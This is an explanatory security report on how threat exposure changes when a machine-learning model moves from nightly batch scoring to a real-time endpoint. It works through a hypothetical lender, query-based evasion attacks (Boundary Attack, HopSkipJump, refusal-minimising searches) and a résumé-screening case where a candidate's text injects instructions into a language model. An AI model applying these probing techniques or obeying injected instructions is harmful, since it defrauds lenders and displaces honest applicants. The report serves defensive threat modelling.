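# Moving an AI system from batch inference to a real-time endpoint: how threat exposure changes

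## Batch scoring and real-time endpoints explained

An organisation can run a trained machine-learning model in two broad ways. In batch scoring, a scheduled offline job runs the model over a stored set of records and saves the results for later use. A real-time endpoint is a network address that accepts a request, runs the model and returns the result while the caller waits. An organisation can move a model from batch scoring to an endpoint without changing the model's parameters. The move does change who can reach the model, how soon they learn its output and what happens as a result, all of which matter to an attacker.

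Teams usually switch from batch scoring to a real-time endpoint because batch predictions go stale. Microsoft's *Deploy machine learning models in production environments*, a guide for Azure cloud users, warns that a batch prediction may no longer be relevant by the time someone reads it. For example, a bank that checks card payments for fraud at midnight detects a stolen card long after the thief has used it. The guide lists fraud detection, speech recognition and recommendations as uses that need an immediate answer. Teams also switch so that the model can handle inputs they didn't foresee. Google's *Production ML systems*, a teaching page for engineers, describes batch scoring as making predictions for common examples ahead of time and storing the results. Such a system handles unforeseen inputs poorly, while a model that runs on demand can score them as they arrive.

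Both companies say that real-time endpoints cost more, because the hardware usually has to run all the time, and that delay becomes a problem in itself. Google also lists being able to verify predictions before use as an advantage of computing them in advance. An organisation that moves to an endpoint usually loses that ability, which may be the move's biggest drawback for security.

### Inference, features and the decision layer

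Microsoft defines inference as applying new input data to a model to generate outputs. The inputs reach the model as features, the separate values it computes on, such as a person's income or number of missed payments. The output is often just a number, such as an estimated probability of default. Turning that output into an action, such as paying out a loan, requires more code, called the decision layer.

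A hypothetical lender uses a model with 20 features to score 5,000 loan applications a day. The applicant supplies 8 of the features, including stated income and the amount requested. The other 12 come from the lender's own records and from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories. With batch scoring, the model runs nightly and staff review the approvals in the morning. After the switch to a real-time endpoint, the model scores each application in 200 milliseconds, and the decision layer pays out approved loans automatically.

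The lender began answering applicants instantly and stopped having a person review approvals before payment. These two changes need not go together. It could have given applicants an instant provisional answer and kept the morning review, or kept the nightly job and paid every approval without review. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a framework based on interviews and workshops with Swedish companies and public bodies. The framework treats serving a model and the application that uses its output as separate processes, and it counts both human use and fully automated execution as ways of using a model. Some of the lender's new exposure comes from the fast answer and some from the missing reviewer, so slowing the answer down would not remove the exposure caused by the lack of review.

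### One record through the nightly job

An applicant fills in the lender's web form at ten on Tuesday morning. The web application writes the 8 answers to a database, where they stay until a scheduler runs the scoring job at one the next morning. The job starts a group of machines, reads the day's 5,000 records from storage and adds the 12 values per applicant that did not come from the form. A scoring script converts all 20 values to the model's input format and runs the model on many records in parallel. The script saves the scores, and the machines shut down.

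A batch job can fail halfway and leave an incomplete set of results. Microsoft suggests writing the scores to a staging area first and moving them to their final destination only when the whole job has succeeded. The purpose is reliability, but staging also lets the lender review a whole night's scores together before anything acts on them, and notice, for example, that the share of approvals has doubled.

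The decision layer then compares each score with a cut-off and produces a list of proposed approvals. Staff open the list at nine on Wednesday and release the payments. The applicant has waited 23 hours, but scoring took very little of that time. Even at 200 milliseconds each, one after another, 5,000 applications would take less than 17 minutes. The timetable therefore causes most of the feedback delay (the time between an attacker submitting an input and seeing its effect), and faster machines would hardly shorten it.

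The applicant never called the model, but his 8 answers reached it through the database. If he lied on the form, the model used those false answers as input.

### One request through the endpoint

Microsoft describes an endpoint as a stable web address that comes with a mechanism for authentication (checking who is calling) and one for authorisation (checking what the caller may do). Behind the address stand one or more deployments, meaning a model together with the code and computing resources that run it. The same application now takes this path:

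1. The web application packs the 8 answers into a request and sends it to the endpoint's address.
2. A gateway, the program that receives traffic from outside, checks the credential attached to the request and forwards the request to a model server.
3. The model server checks that the expected fields are present and of the right type. Jönsson and colleagues place this step before the model so that malformed or dangerous inputs go no further.
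4. A feature lookup fetches the other 12 values, typically from a feature store, a central repository that keeps features ready for quick retrieval.
5. The model runs on all 20 features and produces a score, which the server records.
6. The decision layer compares the score with the cut-off, orders the payment if the application passes, and sends the answer back to the applicant's screen.

All of this has to fit into 200 milliseconds. Microsoft mentions cases in which data retrieval, feature computation, inference, validation, storage and business logic together get 100 milliseconds or less. Engineers call the time allowed for returning an answer a latency budget, and they divide it among the steps that produce the answer. Any security check that the lender adds to the path also uses part of that budget, whereas the morning reviewers did not have to finish within milliseconds.

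The serving stack is the software between the network and the model. It consists of the gateway, the model server, the feature lookup, and any caches and monitoring tools around them. A nightly job can run without much of this software, and each part can have flaws unrelated to machine learning.

Batch and online deployments also differ in availability and in how they handle overload. In Microsoft's comparison of its own products, only the batch deployment can release all its machines between jobs. When more work arrives than the machines can handle, the batch service queues it, while the online service throttles it, limiting the requests it accepts. A flood of applications would have kept the lender's old nightly job running into the morning, but with a real-time endpoint it can leave honest applicants without an answer. On an ordinary day the lender is far below capacity. Its 5,000 applications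 arrive one every 17 seconds on average, so an endpoint that handles each in a fifth of a second is idle about 99 per cent of the time, though it must stay available for the next request.

### Forms in between

Many deployments are neither a nightly job nor an endpoint like the one just described. They differ mainly in whether a caller's own input reaches the model and how long the caller waits for the result.

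The smallest step from the nightly job toward real-time scoring is to run it more often. If the lender scored its applications every five minutes, each run would hold about 17 of them, and the software would otherwise stay the same. It would still process applications in batches, but the feedback delay would fall to minutes for each applicant.

In streaming, applications enter a continuously running pipeline as a sequence of events, and the model scores each one as it arrives rather than on a schedule. The pipeline then passes the score to the next program. No caller holds a connection open, but the score may be ready within a second. Whether an outsider ever sees it depends on what the next program does.

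With an asynchronous interface, a caller submits a request, receives an acknowledgement or a job number, and collects the result later. Microsoft's batch endpoints work roughly this way, with each call starting a batch job that does the scoring. A deployment can therefore have a web address without being real-time, and a lender that believes it has no endpoint because it "only does batch" may still have one in its cloud account. Microsoft notes that an organisation can close either a batch or a real-time endpoint to the public internet and accept requests only from a private network.

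Conversely, a batch system can look like a real-time endpoint if it serves precomputed scores by lookup. The lender could score all its existing customers for a pre-approved loan overnight and store the results. A customer who opens the app the next afternoon sees an offer at once, but the app has only read it from a table, and the model last ran the night before. If she types in a different income, she gets the same offer, because nothing she types reaches the model until a later job picks it up. The quick reply therefore makes the model look much easier to experiment on than it is.

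The word "batch" has a second meaning that causes confusion in design documents. Graphics processors work more efficiently on many inputs at once than on one at a time, so a live model server may hold a request for a few milliseconds, group it with others that arrive close together and run them as one computation. This is called dynamic batching. An endpoint that uses it is still a real-time endpoint for this report's purposes, because callers wait for their answers and get them right away. Dynamic batching also runs strangers' requests together in one computation. The nightly job did this too, but no stranger was waiting to see the result or time it.

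### The vocabulary of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* in its glossary of security terms as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of something, such as a piece of data, an application or a whole environment. The resulting threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and what stands in their way. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises teams to draw the flows of data through a system and then challenge the assumptions behind the design, such as the assumption that all authenticated users have benign intent. The lender also assumes, perhaps without anyone having written it down, that a member of staff sees every approval before the money moves. That stops being true as soon as the lender switches from batch scoring to the real-time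 endpoint.

An attack surface is the set of points where someone could put data into a system, get data out of it or disrupt it. NIST's *attack surface* entry places these points on the system's boundary, which can be drawn around a single component or the whole system. The lender's public web form was already part of its attack surface under batch scoring, but the model itself had no outward-facing point until the lender added the endpoint.

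A trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. Microsoft gives the border between the public internet and a private network as an example, and says that calls across such a boundary often need authentication and that the data may need validation. An applicant's 8 answers cross a trust boundary in both versions. In the nightly version, they cross it in the morning and reach the model many hours later, which leaves the day for checking them. With the endpoint, they cross it and reach the model within the same fifth of a second, and a decision based on the model's output goes back across the boundary to the person who sent them.

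The standard reference on the attacks themselves is *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, a taxonomy that NIST published in March 2025 as AI 100-2. It sorts attacks on predictive models such as the lender's by whether they damage the availability of the system, the integrity of its outputs, or the privacy of the model and its training data. Five terms are enough for most purposes.

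- Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants.
- Model extraction means building a copy of a model, or recovering its parameters, from its answers.
- Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a given record was in its training data.
- Poisoning means interfering with a model's training, by planting or changing training records or by tampering with the model itself.
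- Denial of service means crashing or overloading a system so that other people cannot use it.

The last term comes from general computer security. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "availability breakdown" and include under it the energy-latency attack, which is specific to machine learning. In this attack, the attacker picks inputs that make the model use far more time and power than usual. They leave ordinary attacks on the platform beneath a model to older cybersecurity taxonomies. The lender has to consider both kinds of attack because its endpoint is exposed to both.

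Poisoning is harder to tie to the switch than the other four, and the word "online" can cause confusion. Online inference means answering live, while online learning means updating the model continually from new data, and a system can do one without the other. The real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues collect all involve this kind of updating. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than 24 hours. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. An endpoint whose parameters stay fixed doesn't learn from the requests it receives. If the lender retrains its model on stored applications, a nightly job may well be more exposed to poisoning than such an endpoint.

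Evasion, extraction and membership inference rely instead on what Vassilev and colleagues call query access, the ability to submit inputs to a model and receive its predictions. An attacker with no inside knowledge of the model can mount all three with query access alone, and energy-latency attacks also use it. The lender's applicants already had limited query access under the nightly job, since they could submit one application and receive one decision the next morning. After the switch, the same exchange takes 200 milliseconds, and unless the lender limits attempts, an applicant who dislikes the decision can change a figure and try again.

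## Which properties of a deployment change an attacker's chances

An applicant who can change a figure and try again at once has an advantage over one who has to wait until morning. Felipe Almeida, writing on the engineering blog of the digital bank Nubank, argues that real-time models are more vulnerable to manipulation than batch models because attackers learn faster and businesses often act on the model's output immediately, with nobody checking it. He offers no measurements, but his reasoning is sound, though it doesn't apply to every deployment. Some batch systems have both weaknesses, such as one that scores loan applications every five minutes and automatically pays every approval, while some real-time endpoints have neither.

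Assessing six properties separately is more useful: who can reach the system, who supplies the inputs, how long feedback takes, how many queries an attacker can make, whether decisions take effect without review, and whether callers share a running service. Switching to an endpoint tends to change several of these at once, which is why people talk about the switch as a single risk.

In practice, a system can have some of these properties without others. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and asked what outsiders could do to their systems. About 33 per cent let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs. Another 25 per cent gave outsiders no access to the training data, the inputs, the model or the outputs, and 7 per cent accepted outsiders' inputs without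 showing them any output. About 36 per cent needed results in real time. The respondents described their own systems, and roughly three quarters worked for companies based in Europe or North America, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

### The six properties

Reach means the people and programs that can, directly or indirectly, get an input to the model or an output from it. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, counts both a public interface to a model and a product that uses the model internally as forms of access. Moving to a real-time endpoint normally widens reach. The lender's applicants could already reach the model through the web form, and the endpoint adds anyone who can find its address and obtain a working credential. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a guide for Microsoft's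 security reviewers, warns that many attacks begin with legitimate access to a model's interface. According to MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access*, an attacker can use such access to learn about the model, test an attack and deliver it. A lender that keeps the endpoint on a private network avoids most of this added reach.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists query access and control over the data that a deployed model scores as separate capabilities, because someone who can reach a model doesn't necessarily control its inputs. Almeida says an attack on a model's inputs requires that users can influence some of the features and have an incentive to do so. Loan applicants meet both conditions, since they supply 8 of the 20 features and want the money. Moving to a real-time endpoint doesn't by itself change how many features they control. The number rises if the lender also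 adds features that are only useful in real time, such as an applicant's location or behaviour in the app over the past hour, because applicants can partly control those too.

The lender's feedback delay falls from 23 hours to 200 milliseconds. The delay ends when the attacker sees an effect, which can be much later than when the model finishes. Almeida suggests that a bank could wait some hours before telling mortgage applicants the outcome, even if it is available immediately, because people find it harder to connect an input with its result when the two are far apart. If outsiders never see any effect of their inputs, as may be true of some systems in the 7 per cent group above, the delay is in effect infinite.

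The number of queries is how many inputs an attacker can submit and get answers to. Security researchers distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model completely, from black-box attacks, in which he sees only its answers. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats these as two ends of a scale measured in queries, since someone with unlimited queries would eventually know exactly how the model classifies everything. Under the nightly job, an applicant could have filed fifty applications in a day, but staff would have seen any approvals the next morning. The endpoint will answer as fast as it can run unless the lender sets a limit. Most limits in industry seem to be very strict or absent. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 36.5 per cent of respondents allowed no queries, about 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100, about 16 per cent allowed any number,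 and 13 per cent were in between.

Review matters because a wrong score does no harm until someone or something acts on it. The lender's staff used to see every approval before the loan was paid out. After the switch, they can still watch the overall approval rate, but Google points out that checks on a live model's aggregate predictions detect a problem only after the damage has begun to spread. Teams often drop review when they switch to a real-time endpoint, but the switch doesn't require it.

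The sixth property is whether callers share a running service. The nightly job processed all 5,000 records together, but no applicant was connected to it while it ran. Callers of the endpoint use the same model server, memory and caches at the same time, so one caller's traffic can slow another's request, and a fault can send one caller's data to another. The switch nearly always introduces this sharing, although the lender could run a separate server for some callers, such as a large business partner.

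### Rounds and volume

Feedback delay, accounts and quotas can all slow an attack, but feedback delay limits the number of rounds of queries, whereas accounts and quotas limit the total number of queries. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, define a round as a set of queries in which none depends on the answer to any other. An attacker can send all the queries in a round at once, but has to wait for the answers before planning the next round.

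In time T, an attacker can complete at most T ÷ D rounds, where D is the feedback delay. With m accounts, each limited to q queries per unit of time, the attacker can send at most m × q × T queries. An attack that needs R rounds and N queries therefore takes at least R × D or N ÷ (m × q), whichever is longer.

Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 probes to find a false application that the lender's model approves. This figure comes from research on other kinds of model. NIST reports that recent black-box evasion attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and the attack in *ADBA* (2024), which uses only an image classifier's decisions, succeeded about 90 per cent of the time within that number. Attacking a loan model with 8 adjustable features could take far fewer probes, or more if most of the combinations that would fool it are implausible.

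If each probe depends on the previous answer, the attack needs 1,000 rounds. The nightly job allows one round a day, so the attack takes 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years. An applicant who submits just before the job starts waits only eight hours for an answer, but still can't begin another round until the following night. At the endpoint, 1,000 rounds of 200 milliseconds take 200 seconds.

Now suppose the lender accepts one application a day from each identity, and the attacker controls 100 identities. He can make 100 queries a day, so the same attack on the endpoint takes 10 days. The table lists this combination and some others.

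| How the attacker sends 1,000 probes | Nightly job | Real-time endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| One after another, with no quota | 1,000 days | 200 seconds |
| One after another, 100 identities, one application a day each | 1,000 days | 10 days |
| In 20 rounds of 50, 100 identities, one application a day each | 20 days | 10 days |
| One after another, one identity, one application a day | 1,000 days | 1,000 days |

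Without a quota, switching to real time makes the attack 432,000 times faster. With a strict quota and a single identity, the switch makes no difference, because the quota limits how often the attacker can query, however quickly the answers arrive. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to get more identities, and Almeida expects attackers who meet a limit on attempts to wait longer or acquire more accounts. Using many identities makes the answers harder to interpret, though, because the lender looks up 12 features itself and these differ from one identity to the next. If the attacker changes the income and gets a different answer under a second identity, he can't tell whether the income or the different credit history caused it.

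Quotas on commercial services can be much looser than one query a day. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) mentions that Google's image-recognition service then allowed 1,800 queries a minute, so an attacker could send 1,000 in 33 seconds.

Real attacks often need fewer rounds than queries. Chen and colleagues' evasion attack sends most of its queries in groups, so it takes less time than an earlier attack that mostly sent them one by one. *GAMIN* (2019) describes an attack that reconstructs what a model's training data looked like, using about 320,000 queries on average. At 70 milliseconds each, the queries take about six hours. They would take 876 years against a nightly job that accepted one query a night. But the attack sends 128 queries in each cycle of its own training, so if the job accepts all 128 together as one round, the attack needs 2,500 nights, or just under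 seven years. That is still impractical for most purposes, but the feedback delay provides much less protection than the number of queries suggests.

Whether an attacker can always make up for few rounds with many queries is partly a mathematical question. Balkanski and Singer studied how quickly a program can find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by querying the function's value at chosen points. They proved that for some such functions of n variables, the error after r rounds shrinks no faster than 1/√r, even if the number of queries per round grows as a fixed power of n. Sending one query per round achieves the same rate, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, and extra accounts don't help. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) credits Nemirovski with starting this line of research in the early 1990s by proving a similar result.

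These theorems concern optimisation in general, and the one by Balkanski and Singer applies only while the number of rounds is well below the cube root of n, so they are of very little use for a model with 8 adjustable features. If each feature has three plausible values, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, and an attacker with that many identities could try all of them in a single night. That would more than double the lender's usual 5,000 applications, and staff would probably notice. Still, for a model with few inputs, slow feedback is a weaker defence than the figure of 2.7 years implies.

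Some attackers need almost no feedback from the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds or obtains a similar model, works out a deceptive input on that model and then submits it to the real one. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), which uses "batch" to mean a set of inputs the attacker wants to alter, counts a successful direct transfer as one query. Marshall and colleagues add that the attacker can prepare offline, so the target's owner may see no suspicious traffic. The nightly job offers little protection against this attack, since the attacker needs to submit only one application. Switching to a real-time endpoint does help the attacker if his first attempt fails, because he finds out at once and can try the next candidate.

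### Hard cases

An employer collects résumés through its website, and each night a language model reads them and produces a shortlist. Although this is batch inference, anyone can submit text to the model, and applicants write almost everything it reads. A candidate can include text that the model treats as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a paper from the security consultancy NCC Group, describes a similar weakness in a model that summarises forum threads, where one person's post can change the summary that other users see. If the employer's model compares several résumés at a time, one candidate's injected text might lower the ranking of the others.

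Feedback from the résumé job is very slow. A candidate may hear nothing for weeks and can apply perhaps once, which rules out any attack that needs hundreds of rounds. But the job is already open to prompt injection, and a candidate can test his wording on a public chatbot first and submit only the version that works. Recruiters review the shortlist, so they may notice an absurd candidate near the top, but they are much less likely to notice a good candidate whom the model has wrongly placed at the bottom. If the employer replaced the job with an endpoint that returned a score to each candidate, attackers could practise on the endpoint itself.

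An endpoint that accepts calls from only one internal service can be less protected than it looks, because that service may pass an attacker's data to the model. Suppose the lender puts its model on a private network and lets only the web application call it. An outsider can no longer connect to the model server directly, which removes much of the danger from flaws in that server's software, but the web application still passes every applicant's 8 answers to the model. nccdavid analyses the same arrangement for language models, where a public-facing program forwards users' data to a model, and most of the attacks in that paper assume only that the model reads some data from the attacker. MITRE's *AI-Enabled Product or Service* classes this as indirect access and notes that logs or metadata may reveal details of the model or its inferences.

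The internal endpoint's exposure to attacks through its inputs depends on what the web application sends back. If applicants see an instant decision, they can probe the model almost as if they were calling it themselves. Because the web application makes all the calls, every request carries the same credential, and the model server can't count attempts per applicant unless the application passes on the applicant's identity. If the only caller is instead a program that sends temperature readings from the company's own machines and shows the results to nobody outside, the endpoint gives an outsider less opportunity to attack than the nightly résumé job does, even if it answers in a few milliseconds.

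A company that sells batch scoring might let a customer upload a file of, say, 100,000 records and collect the scores an hour later. The customer chooses every input and gets an answer to each, so one upload provides as many queries as 100 days of probing at 1,000 queries a day. However, an attacker who needs the scores from one upload to choose the next set of queries can do so only 24 times a day. The attack in *GAMIN* takes 2,500 cycles, so it would last about 104 days if each cycle fitted into one upload. An attacker who wants to copy the model may not need to adapt his queries. He can choose a large and varied set of records in advance and train his copy on the scores. For that purpose, this batch interface is more useful to him than a real-time endpoint with a quota of a few hundred queries a day, even though the company may think of batch scoring as safer.

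It is also hard to establish who can reach a service when the customer is a business. Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to ask whether a partner could build its own product on top of the service, and whether the owner could promptly revoke that partner's access. If one of a scoring company's ten customers resells the scores through a public website, the company may be answering queries from thousands of people it doesn't know.

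The last case is a public lookup of precomputed scores. An insurer might score every house in a country for flood risk once a month and let anyone look up an address. As with the lender's pre-approved offers, the answer comes at once but nothing a visitor types reaches the model, so unlimited requests don't help an attacker experiment. To influence a score, he would have to alter the records the insurer computes it from and wait up to a month for the effect.

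The lookup does expose the scores. A patient visitor can download the score for every address and, with public data about the houses, try to train a model that reproduces the scores. Grosse and colleagues found that 44.5 per cent of respondents met the conditions for copying a model if outsiders needed only to see its outputs, and 35.3 per cent if they also had to submit their own inputs. Roughly one system in ten thus lets outsiders see outputs but not choose the inputs. Researchers have paid little attention to this situation, so it is uncertain how well such copying works.

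### Risks that the switch reduces

An endpoint is in some respects safer than batch scoring. The lender's scoring script needs permission to read all the day's applications and the repayment records of everyone who applied, and to write the results. A thief who obtains the script's credential can copy thousands of people's financial records, or change the scores before staff see them. The endpoint needs only one applicant's features at a time, so the lender can give it a much narrower permission. But if its engineers copy the old credential onto a server that accepts outside traffic, they make the script's broad permission easier to exploit.

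A batch job also puts many people's records in the same file. nccdavid gives the example of an attacker who gets a model to add an extra comma to its output, which disrupts a later program that reads the output as comma-separated values. Malformed input can cause similar problems. If an applicant types a quotation mark into the field for his employer's name and the lender's software doesn't handle it properly, the scoring script may read the next several rows as part of that name. One form can then spoil other people's results or stop the run. An endpoint usually receives each application as a separate request, so a malformed one is more likely to fail without affecting the others, although an input that crashes the model server still affects everyone.

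Errors in a batch job can go unnoticed for hours. Suppose a change to the web form causes the lender's system to read monthly incomes as annual ones. The nightly job gives all 5,000 applicants the wrong score, and nobody sees the results until nine. The endpoint handles about 200 applications an hour, so if a sudden fall in approvals triggers an alert within the hour, engineers can stop it after about 200 mistakes. If the error raises approvals instead, staff can still reject the nightly job's long list of bad proposals, but the endpoint will already have paid out the loans.

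An endpoint can also identify the caller, record the request and refuse it before the model runs. A nightly job reads rows from a table, and those rows don't show that forty applications came from the same device unless the web application stored that information. Fast probing is also easier to notice than slow probing. Chen and colleagues note that a service may treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud, and 1,000 nearly identical applications in 200 seconds would fit that description. If the lender recognises the pattern, it can block the account during the attack. With the nightly job, it would have to find and remove the attacker's rows before the job runs at one in the morning.

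## Getting wrong decisions from a live model

To evade a model that answers queries, an attacker usually changes an input repeatedly, using each answer to choose the next change. An endpoint answers quickly enough for a program to do this.

### How repeated answers guide an attack

Suppose the lender adds a quote tool to its website that runs the model and immediately tells visitors whether it would lend to them. An applicant who earns 24,000 a year asks to borrow 20,000, and the tool declines. He enters an income of 90,000, and it approves. A lie that large is easy to spot, so he tries 57,000, halfway between that and his real income. The tool approves again. At 40,500 it declines, so he tries a figure between 40,500 and 57,000. After a few more attempts he knows the smallest lie about his income that still gets the loan. He can then adjust his other answers in the same way, keeping only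 the changes that leave him approved.

The quote tool makes this search easy. On the lender's original endpoint, every approval pays out a loan, so the attacker can't collect dozens of approvals while refining his lie. He has to work from declined applications and take the money at the first approval, which is cruder but may be good enough.

Attack programs change many values at once. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's final decision. It starts from an input that already gets the answer the attacker wants and tries a small random change. It keeps the change if the model still gives that answer and the altered input is closer to the input the attacker wants to submit. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another. On standard image tasks, the alterations were about as small as those from attacks with full knowledge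 of the model.

HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen and colleagues, uses its queries more carefully. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of such attacks, describes its main steps, which are roughly these:

1. Add random noise to the original input until the model gives the wanted answer.
2. Repeatedly halve the gap between the altered input and the original, to find a point on the boundary where the answer changes.
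3. Try n small random changes around that point and compute δ = (1/n) Σ zᵢrᵢ, where rᵢ is a random change and zᵢ is +1 if the model gives the wanted answer and −1 if it doesn't.
4. Move in the direction δ, shortening the step until the model gives the wanted answer, and go back to step 2.

The average δ points away from the boundary, into the region where the model gives the decision the attacker wants. For example, if the approved variations of a loan application mostly have a longer time in the current job, δ will include a longer time in the job. δ is an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input has the most effect on the output, and the attack computes δ using only yes or no answers from the model.

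### Scores and label-only output

An endpoint that returns a score makes the search easier. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose estimated probability of default is below 0.10, and the applicant's is 0.16. He raises his stated income a little and gets 0.14, then restores it and adds a year to his time in the job, which gives 0.15. After nine queries, one for the original application and one for changing each of his eight answers, he has a rough ranking of which lies help most. If the endpoint returned only the decision, all nine responses could be "declined", and he would have learned very little.

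Scores don't always reveal this much. Lenders often use models built from decision trees, which split each feature at certain values, so a small change that crosses no split leaves the score unchanged and the attacker has to try larger ones. Almeida gives the example of a heart disease risk model whose output rises steeply at around age 54. If an insurer based benefits on that model and let customers state their own age, people would eventually find the threshold by trial and error. Instant answers would let them find it in minutes. Label-only output would slow them down only somewhat, since an approval at 55 and a refusal at 53 reveal the threshold just as well.

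### Query counts and success rates

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) write in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that the original Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small alterations reliably, and that later attacks cut this number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. They also tested attacks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and recorded how many queries each attack typically needed to bring the altered image within a fixed distance of the original.

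| Attack | How the test measured the alteration | Median queries | Share in the class the attacker wants to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Overall change to the image | 4,555 | 84% |
| HopSkipJump | Overall change to the image | 1,752 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change to any one pixel value | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS | Largest change to any one pixel value | 328 | 74% |

The Boundary Attack's figure in the table is far below 100,000 partly because the test accepted larger alterations. The table is therefore useful for comparing attacks, but not for predicting how many queries a particular attacker will need. It is even less useful for predicting attacks on loan decisions, because an ordinary photograph prepared for an image model contains about 150,000 numbers, while the lender's applicant can adjust 8.

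Evidence on tabular data, the rows and columns that lenders and fraud teams use, is newer and weaker. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) tested a label-only attack on five public datasets. On the credit card approval dataset, the attack succeeded in 95.84 per cent of cases against XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, and 97.43 per cent against logistic regression, a much simpler method. For comparison, the paper lists Agarwal and Ratha's (2021) black-box results on the same dataset. These range from 32 per cent against a decision tree to 86 per cent against a linear model.

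The newer attack is limited to 10 iterations, but one iteration can involve several queries, and Kazoom and colleagues report no query totals. According to their analysis, the refinement stage needs at most K × d queries, where d is the number of features and K is the maximum number of adjustments per feature. With 8 features and 10 adjustments each, that is at most 80 queries, or 16 seconds at the lender's endpoint, in addition to the queries needed to find the boundary.

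The attack would probably be weaker against the lender than it was in the experiment, for two reasons. First, it ranks features by SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Someone who sees only approvals and refusals doesn't have these values, and would have to estimate them with many more queries or work them out on a similar model. Second, the attack can alter any feature, whereas the lender looks up 12 of its 20 features itself. If the repayment history from the credit bureau largely determines the score, changing the other 8 answers may not be enough to change the decision.

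Applicants are limited even in how they can change the features they control. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses loan approval as an example and requires altered values to stay possible, so a salary can't be negative. This constraint is mild, because it allows a false salary of 90,000 that would fail if the lender asked for a payslip. The paper also assumes the attacker has full access to the model, so its results don't show what an attacker can achieve with queries alone.

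### When refused queries cost more

Most of this research counts every query equally. Debenedetti and colleagues object that many models exist to catch something bad, such as malware or banned images, and that an attacker who gets caught pays more than the price of a query. The service may slow down or close his account. They therefore define the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

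where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged is the number that the model puts in the class the attacker wants to avoid, c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. Between 50 and 84 per cent of the queries from the existing attacks they tested were flagged. If each flagged query risked an account, an attacker would need a great many accounts.

An attacker can reduce the number of refusals by searching differently. The paper compares the task to the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, without breaking too many eggs. Suppose the loan applicant wants to know the largest loan the tool will approve between 10,000 and 20,000, to the nearest 100. Halving the interval each time takes 7 queries, and the tool declines about half of them. Climbing from 10,000 in steps of 100 takes up to 100 queries but only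 one refusal. Climbing in steps of 1,000 until the first refusal, and then in steps of 100 from the last approved amount, takes at most 20 queries and two refusals.

With searches of this kind, Debenedetti and colleagues cut the number of flagged queries RayS needed by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, but the attack then needed 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. The tradeoff was much worse for HopSkipJump, which needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries to cut flagged ones by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. They also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, which was considerably harder to fool than their own models. The modified attack needed 79 flagged queries to reach the same level of alteration that took the original 172. The service charged the same for every query and was meant to receive such images, so the test didn't show whether a real platform would have closed the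 account before the attack finished.

For a lender, the obvious equivalent of a flagged query is a refusal, but the lender decides what consequences a refusal has for the applicant. If the quote tool allows unlimited attempts, c_flagged is close to zero. In the nightly process, approvals were riskier for an attacker than refusals, because staff read the list of proposed approvals and never looked at the refusals. An attacker could collect refusals unnoticed, but a person examined any false application that passed the model. After the switch, nobody looks at either approvals or refusals unless the lender arranges it.

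### Whether real attackers work this way

Security practitioners have long doubted that criminals use any of these algorithms. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers mostly guess and choose whatever method is cheapest. Several of its authors work in industry, including at Meta and Norton. The paper also quotes the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who considers the optimisation behind such attacks inexpensive compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving recognisable traces.

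In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples, the carefully altered inputs that these algorithms produce. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector had given uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. The great majority were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small subset of the rest by hand and found tricks that had been known for decades.

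Other researchers have interpreted what appears to be the same collection differently. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes more than 9,000 phishing sites as having evaded a commercial detector, and treats them as a sign that real attackers are turning to adversarial methods, though these attackers craft their pages using expertise rather than algorithms. "Evaded" seems too strong if the detector was only uncertain and passed the pages to human experts. But a sample of uncertain cases leaves out any page that the detector confidently accepted, and those would be the most successful attacks. Even according to the slides, the claim in the title can't yet be proved.

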